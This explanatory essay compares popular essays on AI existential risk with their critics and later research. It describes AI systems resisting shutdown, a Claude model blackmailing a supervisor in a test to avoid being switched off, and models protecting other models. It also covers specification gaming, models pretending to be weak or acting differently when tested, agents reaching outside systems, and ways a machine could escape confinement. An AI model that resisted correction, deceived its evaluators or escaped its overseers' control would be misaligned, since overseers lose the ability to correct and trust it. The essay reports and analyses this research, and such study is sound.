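The example is easy to follow, but an ordinary chess program never gets beyond taking pieces, because it can only choose moves. To go further, it would have to represent the computer it runs on and be able to act on that computer. Piper covers this by saying that the program will take such steps "if it sees a way", which assumes much of the fourth premise. The argument covers what a very capable planner would have reason to do, but leaves open whether people will build one.

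### What Piper gained from Krakovna's list

Urban and Alexander had to rely mostly on imagined machines. Piper could also use real cases from Victoria Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* (April 2018). Krakovna gathered these from several scattered lists and invited readers to send in more. She wanted clear hacks and excluded solutions that were merely poor.

Piper retells four of these cases. In one, researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump, and measured success by how far the creatures' feet rose off the ground. The creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. A program playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* found a bug that made a key reappear, so it could collect points for the key again. Another program scored points by falsely entering its name as the owner of valuable items. In the fourth case, a program did something that made the platforms in its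 game blink and the score climb towards a million, and the researchers said they didn't know why.

These cases strengthen the second premise because they are real events, involving competent people and programs that nobody would call superintelligent or malicious. Readers can also see exactly what the designers of the jumping creatures forgot to specify, which is harder with a story about the end of the world. With the blinking platforms, unlike in Alexander's examples, the makers couldn't explain the behaviour even after they had seen it. One LessWrong reader called such examples a valuable shortcut in explaining safety problems, because they serve as a "proof of concept".

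Krakovna's list collects cases that had gone wrong, so it can't show how often this happens. Most of Piper's examples come from games, where the designers could see the trick and lost nothing by it. People behave this way too. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares the behaviour to a student copying someone else's homework to get a good mark. The comparison makes the behaviour easier to believe in but also less frightening, because schools can tolerate some copying.

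Piper overreaches when she connects the cases to Omohundro. She writes that systems already work to preserve themselves and acquire resources, in the form of weird glitches in games, but none of her four cases shows this. A creature that grows into a pole, for example, exploits a bad measurement but doesn't preserve itself or acquire resources. The recorded cases support the second premise, but in 2018 the third still rested on argument.

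### Lions, ants and chimps

All three pieces begin, or begin their frightening parts, with the famous warnings. The device was so familiar by 2017 that Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, opened his Scientific American column against the whole idea, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, with Musk, Hawking and Gates. The names give readers a reason to continue, but they don't support any of the four premises, and a physicist and two businessmen are not obvious authorities on how AI systems choose their actions. Alexander does better when he adds Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist.

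The comparisons with animals explain more. Alexander points out that lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, yet live in zoos and on reserves at people's pleasure. Tigers, by contrast, may be a little stronger than lions, but they compete in the same way, so enough lions could overpower them. The comparison supports the idea that a large advantage in intelligence can outweigh any advantage in strength. It fails for an individual, because one person without tools among lions would soon be dead. Alexander raises this objection himself, in the voice of his doubter, and replies that a superintelligence would have all of human technology within reach. That may be right, but then the argument depends on what access people give it. Lions also had no part in designing human beings, whereas people will design the machine. Urban mentions this advantage near the end of his essay, crediting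 Bostrom with the point that humans make the first move.

Piper borrows Hawking's example of an anthill flooded by a dam. It is probably the best image for harm without malice, since nobody needs to hate ants to build a dam. But people have built over anthills for thousands of years, and there are still plenty of ants. The example shows that indifference can kill, while an argument for extinction needs a further reason, such as Urban's claim that the machine would have a use for everyone's atoms. The example also leaves out that an early AI system would need people to run its power stations and replace its parts, whereas the dam's builders don't need the ants.

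Urban prefers to compare humans with chimps. He argues that speeding up a chimp's brain thousands of times would not make it think like a human, because the difference is in the quality of thought. A chimp can become familiar with a skyscraper but can't grasp that people built it. Urban draws intelligence as a staircase and puts a slightly superintelligent machine two steps above humans, as far beyond us as we are beyond chimps. He says in a footnote that the animals' positions are only a rough guess. The comparison makes it plausible that such a machine could do things nobody has thought of.

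Urban then concludes that there is no way to know what a superintelligence will do, and that anyone who claims otherwise doesn't understand the word. But his essay goes on to describe in detail what one would do. If people couldn't predict anything about such a machine, they couldn't predict that it would want resources. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critic of Bostrom's book, uses chimpanzees to make a more modest and better argument that people have a decisive advantage over them even though human power has plenty of limits. A machine could have the same kind of advantage over people without being all-powerful or incomprehensible.

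Urban also frames his whole second part with a comparison in which every species walks along a balance beam, and 99.9 per cent of those that ever lived have fallen off into extinction. Bostrom, as Urban reports him, thinks superintelligence would make it possible for the first time to fall off the other side, into immortality, and would probably knock humanity off one way or the other. The picture conveys how much might be at stake. The statistic adds little, because it covers hundreds of millions of years and is almost no help in judging the next hundred. Urban also uses "immortality" in two senses, a species that never dies out and individual people who never die, and most of his excitement concerns the second.

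The choice leaves out every outcome in between. Urban reports a survey in which AI experts gave, on average, a 17 per cent chance to a roughly neutral outcome from human-level AI. The other answers were "extremely good", "good", "bad" and "extremely bad", so the experts had allowed for ordinary improvement and for serious but survivable harm. Urban reasonably suspects that the neutral share would be lower for superintelligence, but his beam still leaves out disasters that people recover from.

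### Shermer's objections

The most direct of Shermer's four objections is that if a computer "wants" to turn the world into paper clips, it must have emotions. He quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who argues that a machine with wants would live in a world of rewards and punishments, including punishments from us.

The essays invited this objection by using the word "want" freely. Alexander, for example, says that a machine told to cure cancer will "literally just want to cure cancer". But their argument requires only a system that compares possible actions by how far they advance a goal, and Piper's chess program does that without feeling any desire. Turry's ratings of good and bad are rewards and punishments of a sort, and they are part of the problem. Chorost is right that punishment might restrain a machine, but it would also give the machine a reason to get out of the punisher's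 reach.

Shermer also borrows an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who accuses the pessimists of projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto machines. Pinker suggests that AI might just as well develop along female lines, solving problems without any urge to dominate. This is a fair criticism of the films, but it doesn't address the core essays, which claim that a machine would seek power as a means to some other goal, however dull. Pinker's alternative also projects human psychology onto machines, since it gives them a gentle female character in place of an aggressive male one.

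His other two objections are about probability and time. Shermer says every doomsday story depends on a long chain of ifs, and the danger disappears if one of them fails. He quotes the engineer Alan Winfield, who lists five steps, from building human-equivalent AI to failing to pull the plug. The overall probability depends on how likely each step is, as well as on how many there are. Five steps with an even chance each give about 3 per cent, and five at 90 per cent each give 59 per cent. Shermer and Winfield don't estimate the steps, but the core essays don't either, and a vivid story like Turry's can easily make readers miss how many steps it requires.

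Shermer argues that AI has developed more slowly than people predicted, so there will be plenty of opportunity to build in safeguards. He mentions DeepMind's work on a "big red button", though whether such a button would work is disputed. His objection is oddly close to the essays' own advice, since somebody has to design the safeguards before they are needed, and Urban, Alexander and Piper all wanted more people to start. They disagree with Shermer about speed. If he is right that change will be gradual, the work can start later.

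He ends by pointing out that apocalyptic predictions have come true "zero percent" of the time. That record should make anyone cautious about the next one, but it is less informative than it looks, because if a prediction of total extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to count it.

### Cegłowski on the argument

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave the best-known talk against the idea in Zagreb on 29 October 2016, less than six weeks after Alexander's FAQ. He published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still introducing readers to it in June 2026.

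Cegłowski criticizes Bostrom's argument, which he divides into six premises: thinking minds exist; the brain is ordinary matter; many kinds of mind are possible, including some much cleverer than ours; computers can still get much faster; an artificial mind would work at a computer's speed; and it would want to improve itself. All six support the claim that a machine could become extremely powerful. He gives less attention to the later claim that its values would not resemble ours, so most of his objections are to the premise that computers can still get much faster.

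Cegłowski illustrates the argument with a parody in which a team builds a robot to tell jokes, and it becomes good enough to help with its own redesign. The researchers go home for the weekend, and by Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human. Everyone who hears it dies laughing, and the robot sets off in search of other species to amuse. Cegłowski says he wants to vaccinate his audience against the idea. The parody follows the same steps as the Turry story and is only slightly sillier. It shows how easy such a story is to write and how much of the plot happens while nobody is watching, but it doesn't refute the steps themselves.

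Cegłowski's objections to the argument include three about animals. He says that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, and that a machine on a server would be in a similar position. Even a muscular Einstein would have had to use force, which has nothing to do with intelligence. And in the 1930s the Australian army went after emus with machine guns and lost. Matthew Gray answered for MIRI in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). He says a program with an internet connection can hire people, trade shares and rent computers, so it could pay somebody to deal with the cat. People are also easier to persuade than cats, because they act on language and abstract ideas. He answers the emu example with rats, which people once fought with clubs and now fight with poison and birth control. Gray's case is stronger, because a machine that can talk to people and pay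 them is not much like a man alone with a cat.

Another objection, from Cegłowski, is that intelligence belongs to whole civilisations more than to single minds. His example is the professor in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, a brilliant castaway who still can't build a boat. Alexander had already raised this point with his example of a lone human among lions. Gray replies that a machine could copy itself, so that a rack of computers would hold several villages of Einsteins who instantly share whatever one of them learns. This reply addresses the shortage of clever people better than it addresses the need for factories, instruments and experiments, which take time.

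The remaining objections to the fourth premise concern whether a machine's intelligence can keep growing. Intelligence may not be a single quantity that a machine can keep increasing. A surgeon can't make himself a genius by operating on the part of his brain that does surgery. Children need years of contact with other people before they can think well, and an AI might too. The successes of 2016 came from training fairly simple networks on large amounts of data, and these networks have no obvious part that a machine could adjust to improve itself. Gray answers that programs, unlike surgeons, can install improvements and restart, and that they can gather experience far faster than a person. He calculates that a year of patient visits to Britain's National Health Service would give a medical program the equivalent of fifty thousand years of a doctor's practice. This assumes that a program learns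 as much from each visit as a doctor does.

Two of Cegłowski's objections concern motive. The first is that complex minds probably have complex motives, so a clever paper-clip machine might spend its days writing poems about paper clips. The second is that his most brilliant roommate did nothing but smoke and play *World of Warcraft*. Gray answers the first by comparing the machine to a corporation, which can organise itself in very complicated ways to pursue the simple aim of making money. The example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because the people in a corporation have other motives and obey laws. His answer to the second is better. Companies earn money from systems that solve more problems faster, and nobody is paying for a lazy one. He adds that it is easier to specify maximising something than to specify a limited effort. Alexander gives no reason to expect open-ended goals, and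 this partly supplies one. Gray also accepts that limited goals would be safer, and says researchers need to work out how to build systems that have them.

Cegłowski objects that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of writing a perfect moral code for a superintelligence. He mentions the thieves who drained tens of millions of dollars through a flaw in Ethereum, a system for turning contracts into software. His objection is a good reason to doubt one proposed remedy, but also to believe the second premise of the argument he opposes, that the makers will leave something important out of the goal.

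### Cegłowski on the believers

The second half of the talk is about people. Cegłowski imagines robed visitors at the door with an irrefutable argument that a UFO is coming. Taking the inside view means examining their argument, while taking the outside view means noticing their robes. He admits that he is easily persuaded, and recalls that Scott Alexander wrote about being convinced by one crackpot history after another until he stopped trusting his reaction to clever arguments.

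Cegłowski says that, seen from outside, the belief in superintelligence is a religion for atheists. It has an all-powerful being, an approaching end, a demand for money and four routes to immortality. Believers multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers of future people until no other cause seems worth their time. They come to see themselves as comic-book heroes, and some imitate the machine they fear. Silicon Valley's believers, he says, seem to be working through Bostrom's list of the skills an AI would need to conquer the world, which includes strategy, hacking and social manipulation, and his favourite example is Sam Altman. Meanwhile, he says, the industry neglects what people are already doing to each other with surveillance and data.

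The charge fits some of the core essays much better than others. Urban writes about the galaxy, nanobots and the longing not to die, and he says that none of humanity's other problems matters by comparison. Alexander has much less of this, and Piper almost none. Her readers can accept that programs exploit badly chosen scores without believing that anyone will live forever. Gray makes the same point about the movement in general, that a person can think AI safety is important and still doubt molecular nanotechnology or have no interest in settling the galaxy.

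Gray's main reply is that the outside view has limits. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but that was not a good reason to bet against the Wright brothers. He says that once people have heard the arguments, the arguer's appearance should count for little. This is sound advice for readers who can judge the arguments. Most readers of the core essays couldn't check a claim about self-improving software, so it was reasonable for them to ask who was making it and why. The writers knew this, which is why they mentioned Hawking, Gates and Musk near the top. Since they had used prominent supporters to impress readers, they could hardly object when a critic looked at the other supporters.

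Cegłowski also calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because it is fun, interesting and impossible to test by experiment. The last point was largely true of the essays' main examples in 2016, since nobody could test Turry or the pi machine. Krakovna's list weakened the complaint two years later, at least for the second premise, because anyone with a badly designed score and a learning program could watch the problem happen. The list offered no comparable evidence on whether a machine would try to seize computers or protect itself.

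## How did they answer "why not just switch it off, lock it up or give it rules?"

A reader can accept that a machine might pursue a harmful goal and still think the danger is easy to deal with, because people will own the machine, its power supply and the building around it. Alexander takes this reply the most seriously and considers six remedies: isolating the machine, switching it off, testing it while it is weak, giving it rules, telling it to do what people want, and giving it human values. Piper covers the off switch and isolation in her fifth question. Urban deals with most of the list while explaining how people failed to stop Turry, the note-writing machine in his story.

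Alexander is surer of some answers than of others. He opens with "No" on whether people could turn the machine off, "Yes, but it might not work" on testing a weak machine first, and "Maybe" on telling it to follow people's present wishes. In 2016 he had little evidence beyond thought experiments. Researchers have since tried versions of several remedies on language models, so some of his answers can now be compared with results.

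### Switching it off

Alexander returns to his pi machine, which will calculate no digits if its owners switch it off or reprogram it. A machine that compares outcomes only by counting digits will therefore try to stop them, even though nobody programmed it to fear death. This assumes that the machine gives no weight to its owners' wish to stop it, and that it has some means of resisting. Alexander concedes that a safely contained machine could do little, so his "No" depends on his case against isolation.

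Piper argues that people might not know when to use the off switch, or that it might be useless by the time they do. This is easier to defend than a claim that the switch can never work. She says a smart machine would predict what makes people nervous and avoid doing it. If they asked about its intentions, it would give whichever answer was least likely to get it shut off. It might also pretend to be less capable than it was, so that researchers would give it more computing power and data. By the time anyone saw a reason to act, it might have copied itself to other computers.

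Urban makes the strongest claims. In his story, the AI Turry's seemingly innocent request for samples of slang is a calculated way of getting online. During her one hour there, she stores the vital parts of her code on other companies' servers. Urban then calls any attempt to contain a superintelligence laughable, and compares unplugging it to a spider's plan to starve a human by withholding a web. This reasoning would rule out any remedy, since one can always say that a superintelligence would find a way around it. It also applies only to a machine far more capable than people, so it gives no guidance about the weaker ones that come first.

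Philosophers have since formalized Alexander's reasoning. David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley about a machine with an off button that someone may press. The machine can leave the button alone or act to make a press less or more likely. Thornley shows that, under six assumptions about the machine's preferences, it will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. The pi machine has this preference because it can't calculate digits while it is off.

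One of the six assumptions is that the machine has no preference about whether it interferes with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad points out that some natural replies to the theorem involve rejecting this assumption. He also describes his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when he asks. If designers could build a machine whose preferences gave way to requests like this, it might be both capable and easy to stop. The theorem describes machines that would resist being switched off, but doesn't show that people will build them.

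Thorstad has two further objections to the argument in its ordinary form. First, a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so we can't tell what it will do just from the fact that survival would help one of them. Second, an argument about extinction has to cover machines whose actions would lead to extinction, and extinction would defeat many goals. The pi machine avoids both objections only because Alexander gave it a single goal that has nothing to do with people.

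### What happened when researchers tried it

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, began reporting shutdown experiments in 2025. Thorstad describes the fullest version, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, and the model had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would trigger a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as having resisted if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which Thorstad calls the three most capable, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

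The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 2 per cent of runs in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When they added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when they gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

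A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the original instructions were unclear. The models were told to finish the problems, and then told that continuing would stop them from finishing. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes how the team rebuilt the test for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the team told the model | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
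|---|---|
| Solve the problems (the shutdown notice arrives partway through) | 7% |
| The same, with advance warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and here is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% |
| Solve the problems, then shut down once you have submitted the answers | 100% |

The team also ran the last three versions 500 times each on o3 and on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and both models complied every time. The 7 per cent looks worse than it is because the DeepMind team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work or submit answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The perfect scores also call for some caution, since a model with a true failure rate of 3 in 1,000 would complete 1,000 runs without a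 failure about one time in twenty. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere, and Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well in DeepMind's test.

The DeepMind team concluded that confusion about priorities explains the behaviour better than a survival drive does. It regards the results as evidence of the risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intended any harm, and only weak evidence that models pursue aims of their own. This doesn't necessarily refute the essays, because Alexander's pi machine has no survival drive either. It resists because it can't finish its calculation when it is off, and the models seem to have resisted for roughly the same reason, to finish their maths problems. One commenter on the DeepMind post made this objection, adding that a clear instruction had merely outweighed the reasoning this time. Another participant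 replied that the models may have reasoned only about the task in front of them, which wouldn't show that training has given them a general habit of staying switched on.

The full compliance once the problems were finished also fits Alexander's distinction between goals that have an end and goals that don't. But he was wrong about how these systems respond to requests. His machine would have ignored a polite request to put shutdown first, because its only goal was to produce digits and obeying wouldn't produce more of them. When Gemini, o3 and GPT-5 were given such requests, their resistance almost disappeared. For these models, his "No" should be "Not always", and the answer depends heavily on how clearly people write the instructions.

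Thorstad gives several reasons not to read more into the Palisade results. They come from one kind of task, in which nobody would have been harmed, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the thirteen models, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. He suggests that the other twelve could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is a fair description of AI systems in general, but Piper's worry was about the least cautious developer, and for that worry a single model that resists shutdown matters most, even if the other twelve comply. Thorstad also argues that the technical schemes for making machines accept shutdown reduce performance considerably, which would give a careless developer a reason to skip them.

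In a more alarming experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to a set of invented emails, from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5pm and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists attempted self-preservation and blackmail among possible early warnings of a loss of control, but says that they appeared in controlled experiments under specific circumstances. These results show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

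None of the core essays considers whether one machine might protect another. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they had information that those models were part of the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human concern for others, which presumably appears throughout their training data, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If they are imitating people, the behaviour has a different source from the one Omohundro and the essays described, because a model could copy how people protect each other without calculating that survival would help it reach a goal.

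### Locking it away

Alexander first supposes that people could confine a superintelligence perfectly, in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. He calls this machine "possibly safe but definitely useless", because people built it to do things like cure cancer. If the experts ask for a cure and it gives them the formula for a drug, people can benefit only by manufacturing a chemical that a dangerous machine designed and injecting it into millions of patients. That may be enough for the machine to do harm, even though it has no other way to affect the world.

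The argument cleverly avoids assuming that the machine escapes, but it does assume that people can't check what the machine gives them. Alexander leaves out the checks a new drug normally goes through before anyone is injected with it. Chemists would analyse it, and regulators would demand trials. Those checks would catch a fast poison, though perhaps not one that took ten years to act. Other answers, such as mathematical proofs, are easier to verify, because a mathematician can check each step without trusting whoever wrote it. So isolation would restrict people to the answers they could check, which is a serious limitation but leaves the machine far from useless. Alexander shows that there is a trade-off between safety and usefulness, then relies on a different argument, that some less careful team will eventually let its machine out.

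Urban thinks no prison would hold a superintelligence. He says it could persuade its guards as easily as an adult persuades a four-year-old, or perhaps send out signals by moving its own electrons. The electron idea is a guess, as he more or less admits. The persuasion argument is stronger, because a prison with human guards depends on their judgement.

Piper gives the most practical answer, that developers won't isolate their systems in the first place. The internet is a rich source of training data, and a system needs access to it to make money for its creators. Her example is the stock market, where fast-reacting algorithms already did more than half of the trading. She agrees that connecting AI systems to the internet is probably a terrible idea but expects people to keep doing it. In Urban's story, by contrast, the whole industry normally isolates its systems, and Turry's makers are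 the exception.

Events have followed Piper's account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. It also describes AI agents, which can act in the world with limited human oversight, as increasingly capable and reliable. Companies connected most of these systems for the commercial reasons she gave, although assistants for the public became a more familiar product than share-trading programs. Alexander had expected much the same, noting that AlphaGo had an internet connection and asking why the first superintelligence wouldn't have one.

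Isolation still matters while developers are testing a system. In August 2026 OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each reported that OpenAI agents had reached outside systems during testing. The essays had described a superintelligence outwitting its guards, but these agents were existing systems. The incident suggests that Urban and Alexander overestimated how capable an AI must be to escape, though it doesn't prove that careful isolation is impossible.

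### Testing it while it is weak

Alexander argues that testing a machine before it becomes powerful would not show whether its goal is good or bad. He imagines a machine of roughly human ability that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and expects to become superintelligent later. If it tries to seize computers now, it will probably fail, and its handlers will reprogram it. If it calculates quietly, they may let it grow, and then it can take what it needs. The machine therefore has a reason to behave just as one with a good goal would.

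Alexander then adds a reason that doesn't involve deception. A machine of ordinary ability has only ordinary options. If its makers tell it to cure cancer, it can do no better than train as a doctor or work in a laboratory, whatever it would do with more power. He lists three explanations for a machine that becomes a diligent cancer researcher, and testing it while it is weak can't show which is true. Its makers may have given it the right goal, it may be sincere for now but likely to choose something terrible once it can, or it may be pretending.

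The argument about deception assumes that the machine already has the wrong goal, plans far ahead, and knows when people are watching. The last of these is the easiest to measure, and researchers have studied it a lot. They call it evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that an exchange is a test and not real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed these to twelve models and asked each one up to five questions about every record, such as whether its purpose was to get a task done or to measure performance. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Newer models from the same company scored higher, with Anthropic's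 rising from 0.76 to 0.89, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83.

These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The method assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The real-use records came from public collections, which may not resemble the conversations that companies see.

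Models also mention the subject without prompting. Anthropic reported that during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate at which the model said it was probably in a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent. But unprompted remarks are a poor guide to what a model has recognised. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two later Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified the test 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5 per cent. Yet unprompted remarks about being in a test fell from 11 per cent with Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent with Opus 4.6. Anyone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested, although it was much more aware.

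Recognising a test matters because models sometimes behave differently when they do. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes studies that link unprompted remarks about tests with more refusals and inflated safety scores. That link alone doesn't show that awareness causes refusals, since an obviously artificial request might provoke both the remark and the refusal. Other researchers therefore altered the models' internal signals for being in a test and found that this changed how readily the models complied with harmful requests, so awareness of the test was causing at least part of the difference.

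This supports one step in Alexander's argument, but his machine behaves well to protect a secret plan, and nothing in these studies shows that models have one. A model might behave better in tests because training rewarded caution with prompts that looked like tests. Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse, if it recognises a simulation and treats the consequences as unreal. Gemini's reasoning in the shutdown experiment shows how this could happen. It considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of the runs where it failed to comply at once, and in 89 per cent of the failures that occurred after a warning.

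But a good test score may not carry over to real use, whether or not the model has a secret plan. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* accepts that this makes test results less trustworthy, and asks for tests that models can't distinguish from real settings. Alexander's "Yes, but it might not work" has therefore held up better than his "No" to the off switch. This research doesn't affect his less prominent point about options, because even a perfectly disguised test can't reveal what a system would do with abilities it doesn't yet have.

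### Giving it rules

The simplest rule is to tell a machine meant to cure cancer not to kill anybody. Alexander replies that this leaves the machine's goal unchanged. If launching missiles would certainly end cancer today, and research has a 50 per cent chance of ending it within five years, the machine still ranks the missiles first. The rule is only an obstacle, and a clever machine will look for a way round it.

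He then imagines how the machine would get around the rule. It removes the rule from its own program, so the programmers forbid that. It builds a copy of itself without the rule, so they forbid that too. Even if they block every such trick, they still have to word the rule correctly. A machine that releases a deadly virus could claim that the virus did the killing. If they forbid it to cause any death at all, they may rule out a real cure, because one of the million people it saves will probably go on to murder someone.

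Alexander's argument assumes a machine with a goal and a separate rule that nothing makes it respect for its own sake. For such a machine, he makes a good case, though not a proof, that programmers would miss a loophole. He says more than once that a machine may be better at finding loopholes than people are at closing them, which is a reason to expect failure sooner or later. But he chose that design, and a machine that treated killing as bad in itself, along with cancer, would have no reason to look for a way round the rule.

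Urban objects to the idea of teaching a machine a moral code and ordering it to uphold that code. He argues that people would never agree on one, and that if they did, it would bind their descendants to the moral ideas of the early twenty-first century. He asks readers to imagine living today under the ideals of the Middle Ages. This objection would apply even if the machine followed the code perfectly. It is a reason to let people change the code, which again raises the question of whether a powerful machine would let them.

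### Telling it to do what people want

A programmer might try to avoid all this by asking the machine to cure cancer in the way the programmer wants. Alexander answers that the machine could satisfy this request either by developing a medicine or by changing what the programmer wants. If the machine is good enough at persuasion, or can operate on brains, making the programmer want a nuclear war and then starting one may be quicker.

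This example is far-fetched even for the FAQ, but the instruction really is ambiguous, because "what I want" doesn't specify when. If it means what the programmer wants at the end, the machine can succeed by changing what the programmer wants. Alexander's imaginary questioner sees this and proposes the obvious fix, which is to use the wishes people have now, before the machine can influence them.

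Alexander's answer to this is "Maybe." He mentions a real proposal of this kind, called causal validity semantics, and says nobody has yet proved it disastrously flawed. But he has practical doubts. Earlier proposals also sounded good until people thought about them longer. Someone would have to turn the idea into a program more complicated than any before it, and they couldn't test it safely, because a superintelligence with a mistake in its goal would resist correction. This shows only that the remedy would have to work the first time, and only if the machine becomes too powerful to correct before anyone notices the mistake. The objection is much weaker if improvement is slow enough for people to find and fix mistakes along the way.

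### Giving it human values

Alexander's preferred solution is a machine that understands human morality and agrees with it. It would already want to cure cancer, and it would reject missiles for the same reason people do. Programmers could stop trying to outwit it and might not even need to give it orders. It could turn down a request to work on cancer if it thought global warming was more urgent.

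The difficulty is getting morality into the machine. Philosophers have argued about it for thousands of years without producing anything precise enough to program, and a system that followed the King of Saudi Arabia's morality might not suit the average American. Alexander suggests describing morality to the machine as the thing that makes intuitive sense to people but is hard to explain, and letting the machine work out the details. He admits that this could also have loopholes and that one mistake might be disastrous.

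Urban reaches a similar conclusion. The best attempt he found was Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which would have a machine act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be, where their wishes agreed. This at least addresses his worry about the Middle Ages, because the machine would aim at what people would come to think. Urban says he is definitely not excited about entrusting humanity to a computer's reading of that definition, but he thinks enough smart people might eventually work something out.

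Both proposals work very well if the makers succeed completely, but they remove the chance to correct values that are only almost right. Neither author discusses this. Alexander says that any machine with a goal will try to keep that goal. A machine with almost the right values would therefore defend the part that was wrong, believing that it was acting for everyone's good.

### The written principles of today's developers

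Developers have since combined these remedies in a way the essays didn't foresee. They describe in ordinary language how a model should behave, then train it to behave that way. OpenAI publishes its principles as the Model Spec. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and uses it to train its Claude models.

The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from the businesses that build on its models, and ranks those above the user's. This is a sensible response to the sort of conflict that confused the models in the shutdown tests. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, but most of it explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. Anthropic hopes that a model that has learned the reasons will cope with cases that no rule covers.

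Alexander's game of loopholes only partly fits this approach. He pictured adding a rule to a machine that already had a fixed goal, but developers use the same training to shape both what a model tries to do and what it refuses to do. He also assumed that somebody would have to translate morality into mathematics. A language model has learned from so much human writing that its makers can use a word like "honest" without defining it, and the model will usually apply it much as people do. That removes much of the difficulty he described, but developers still have to find out whether the model has adopted the principles or has only learned to produce the right answers when someone is checking.

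Anthropic seems to take that problem seriously, because its constitution departs on one important point from Alexander's ideal of a machine good enough to refuse its makers. It asks Claude to have good values of its own but, for now, to give higher priority to not undermining human oversight because, it says, training is imperfect and might have left a model with mistaken values that nobody has noticed. Anthropic wants a model that may object to an order but won't resist correction, which goes some way towards protecting people from the near miss.

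The evidence on how well such principles hold is mixed and mostly comes from artificial tests. Anthropic had been training models on a written constitution since 2023, and Claude 4 still resorted to blackmail in the experiment with the invented emails. The Palisade results show how differently models from different companies can respond to the same instruction. But that instruction was in the prompt and wasn't a principle the models had been trained on, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

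Better scores from later models would not entirely settle the matter either, since a model may recognise that it is being tested. Developers could learn more from real conversations, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, but those would mostly show how it handles everyday requests.

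## When did they expect powerful AI, and how fast did they think it would improve?

How long people have to find a working remedy depends on when powerful AI arrives and how quickly it then improves. Urban gives the most dates. Alexander gives one, then invents several timetables to illustrate different speeds of improvement. Piper gives no arrival date and says that people in the field disagree intensely about timing.

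Some of these dates are forecasts, and others are only illustrations. Readers can easily confuse the two, because a vivid illustration is easier to remember than the median answer to a survey.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI as likely as not by 2040 | A survey of experts, which Urban and Alexander both cite | Forecast |
| Superintelligence around 2060 | Urban's own estimate from the same survey | Rough forecast |
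| Human-level AI by 2029, the "singularity" by 2045 | Kurzweil, as Urban reports him | Forecast |
| Machines at or beyond Einstein's level by 2120, 2066 or 2055 | Alexander's three timetables | Illustration |
| From a four-year-old's level to superintelligence in two and a half hours | Urban's first part | Illustration |
| A breakthrough every second by 29 March | Alexander's example of self-improvement | Illustration |

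### The survey behind 2040 and 2060

The 2040 figure comes from a questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013 they sent it to 549 people and got 170 replies. They asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

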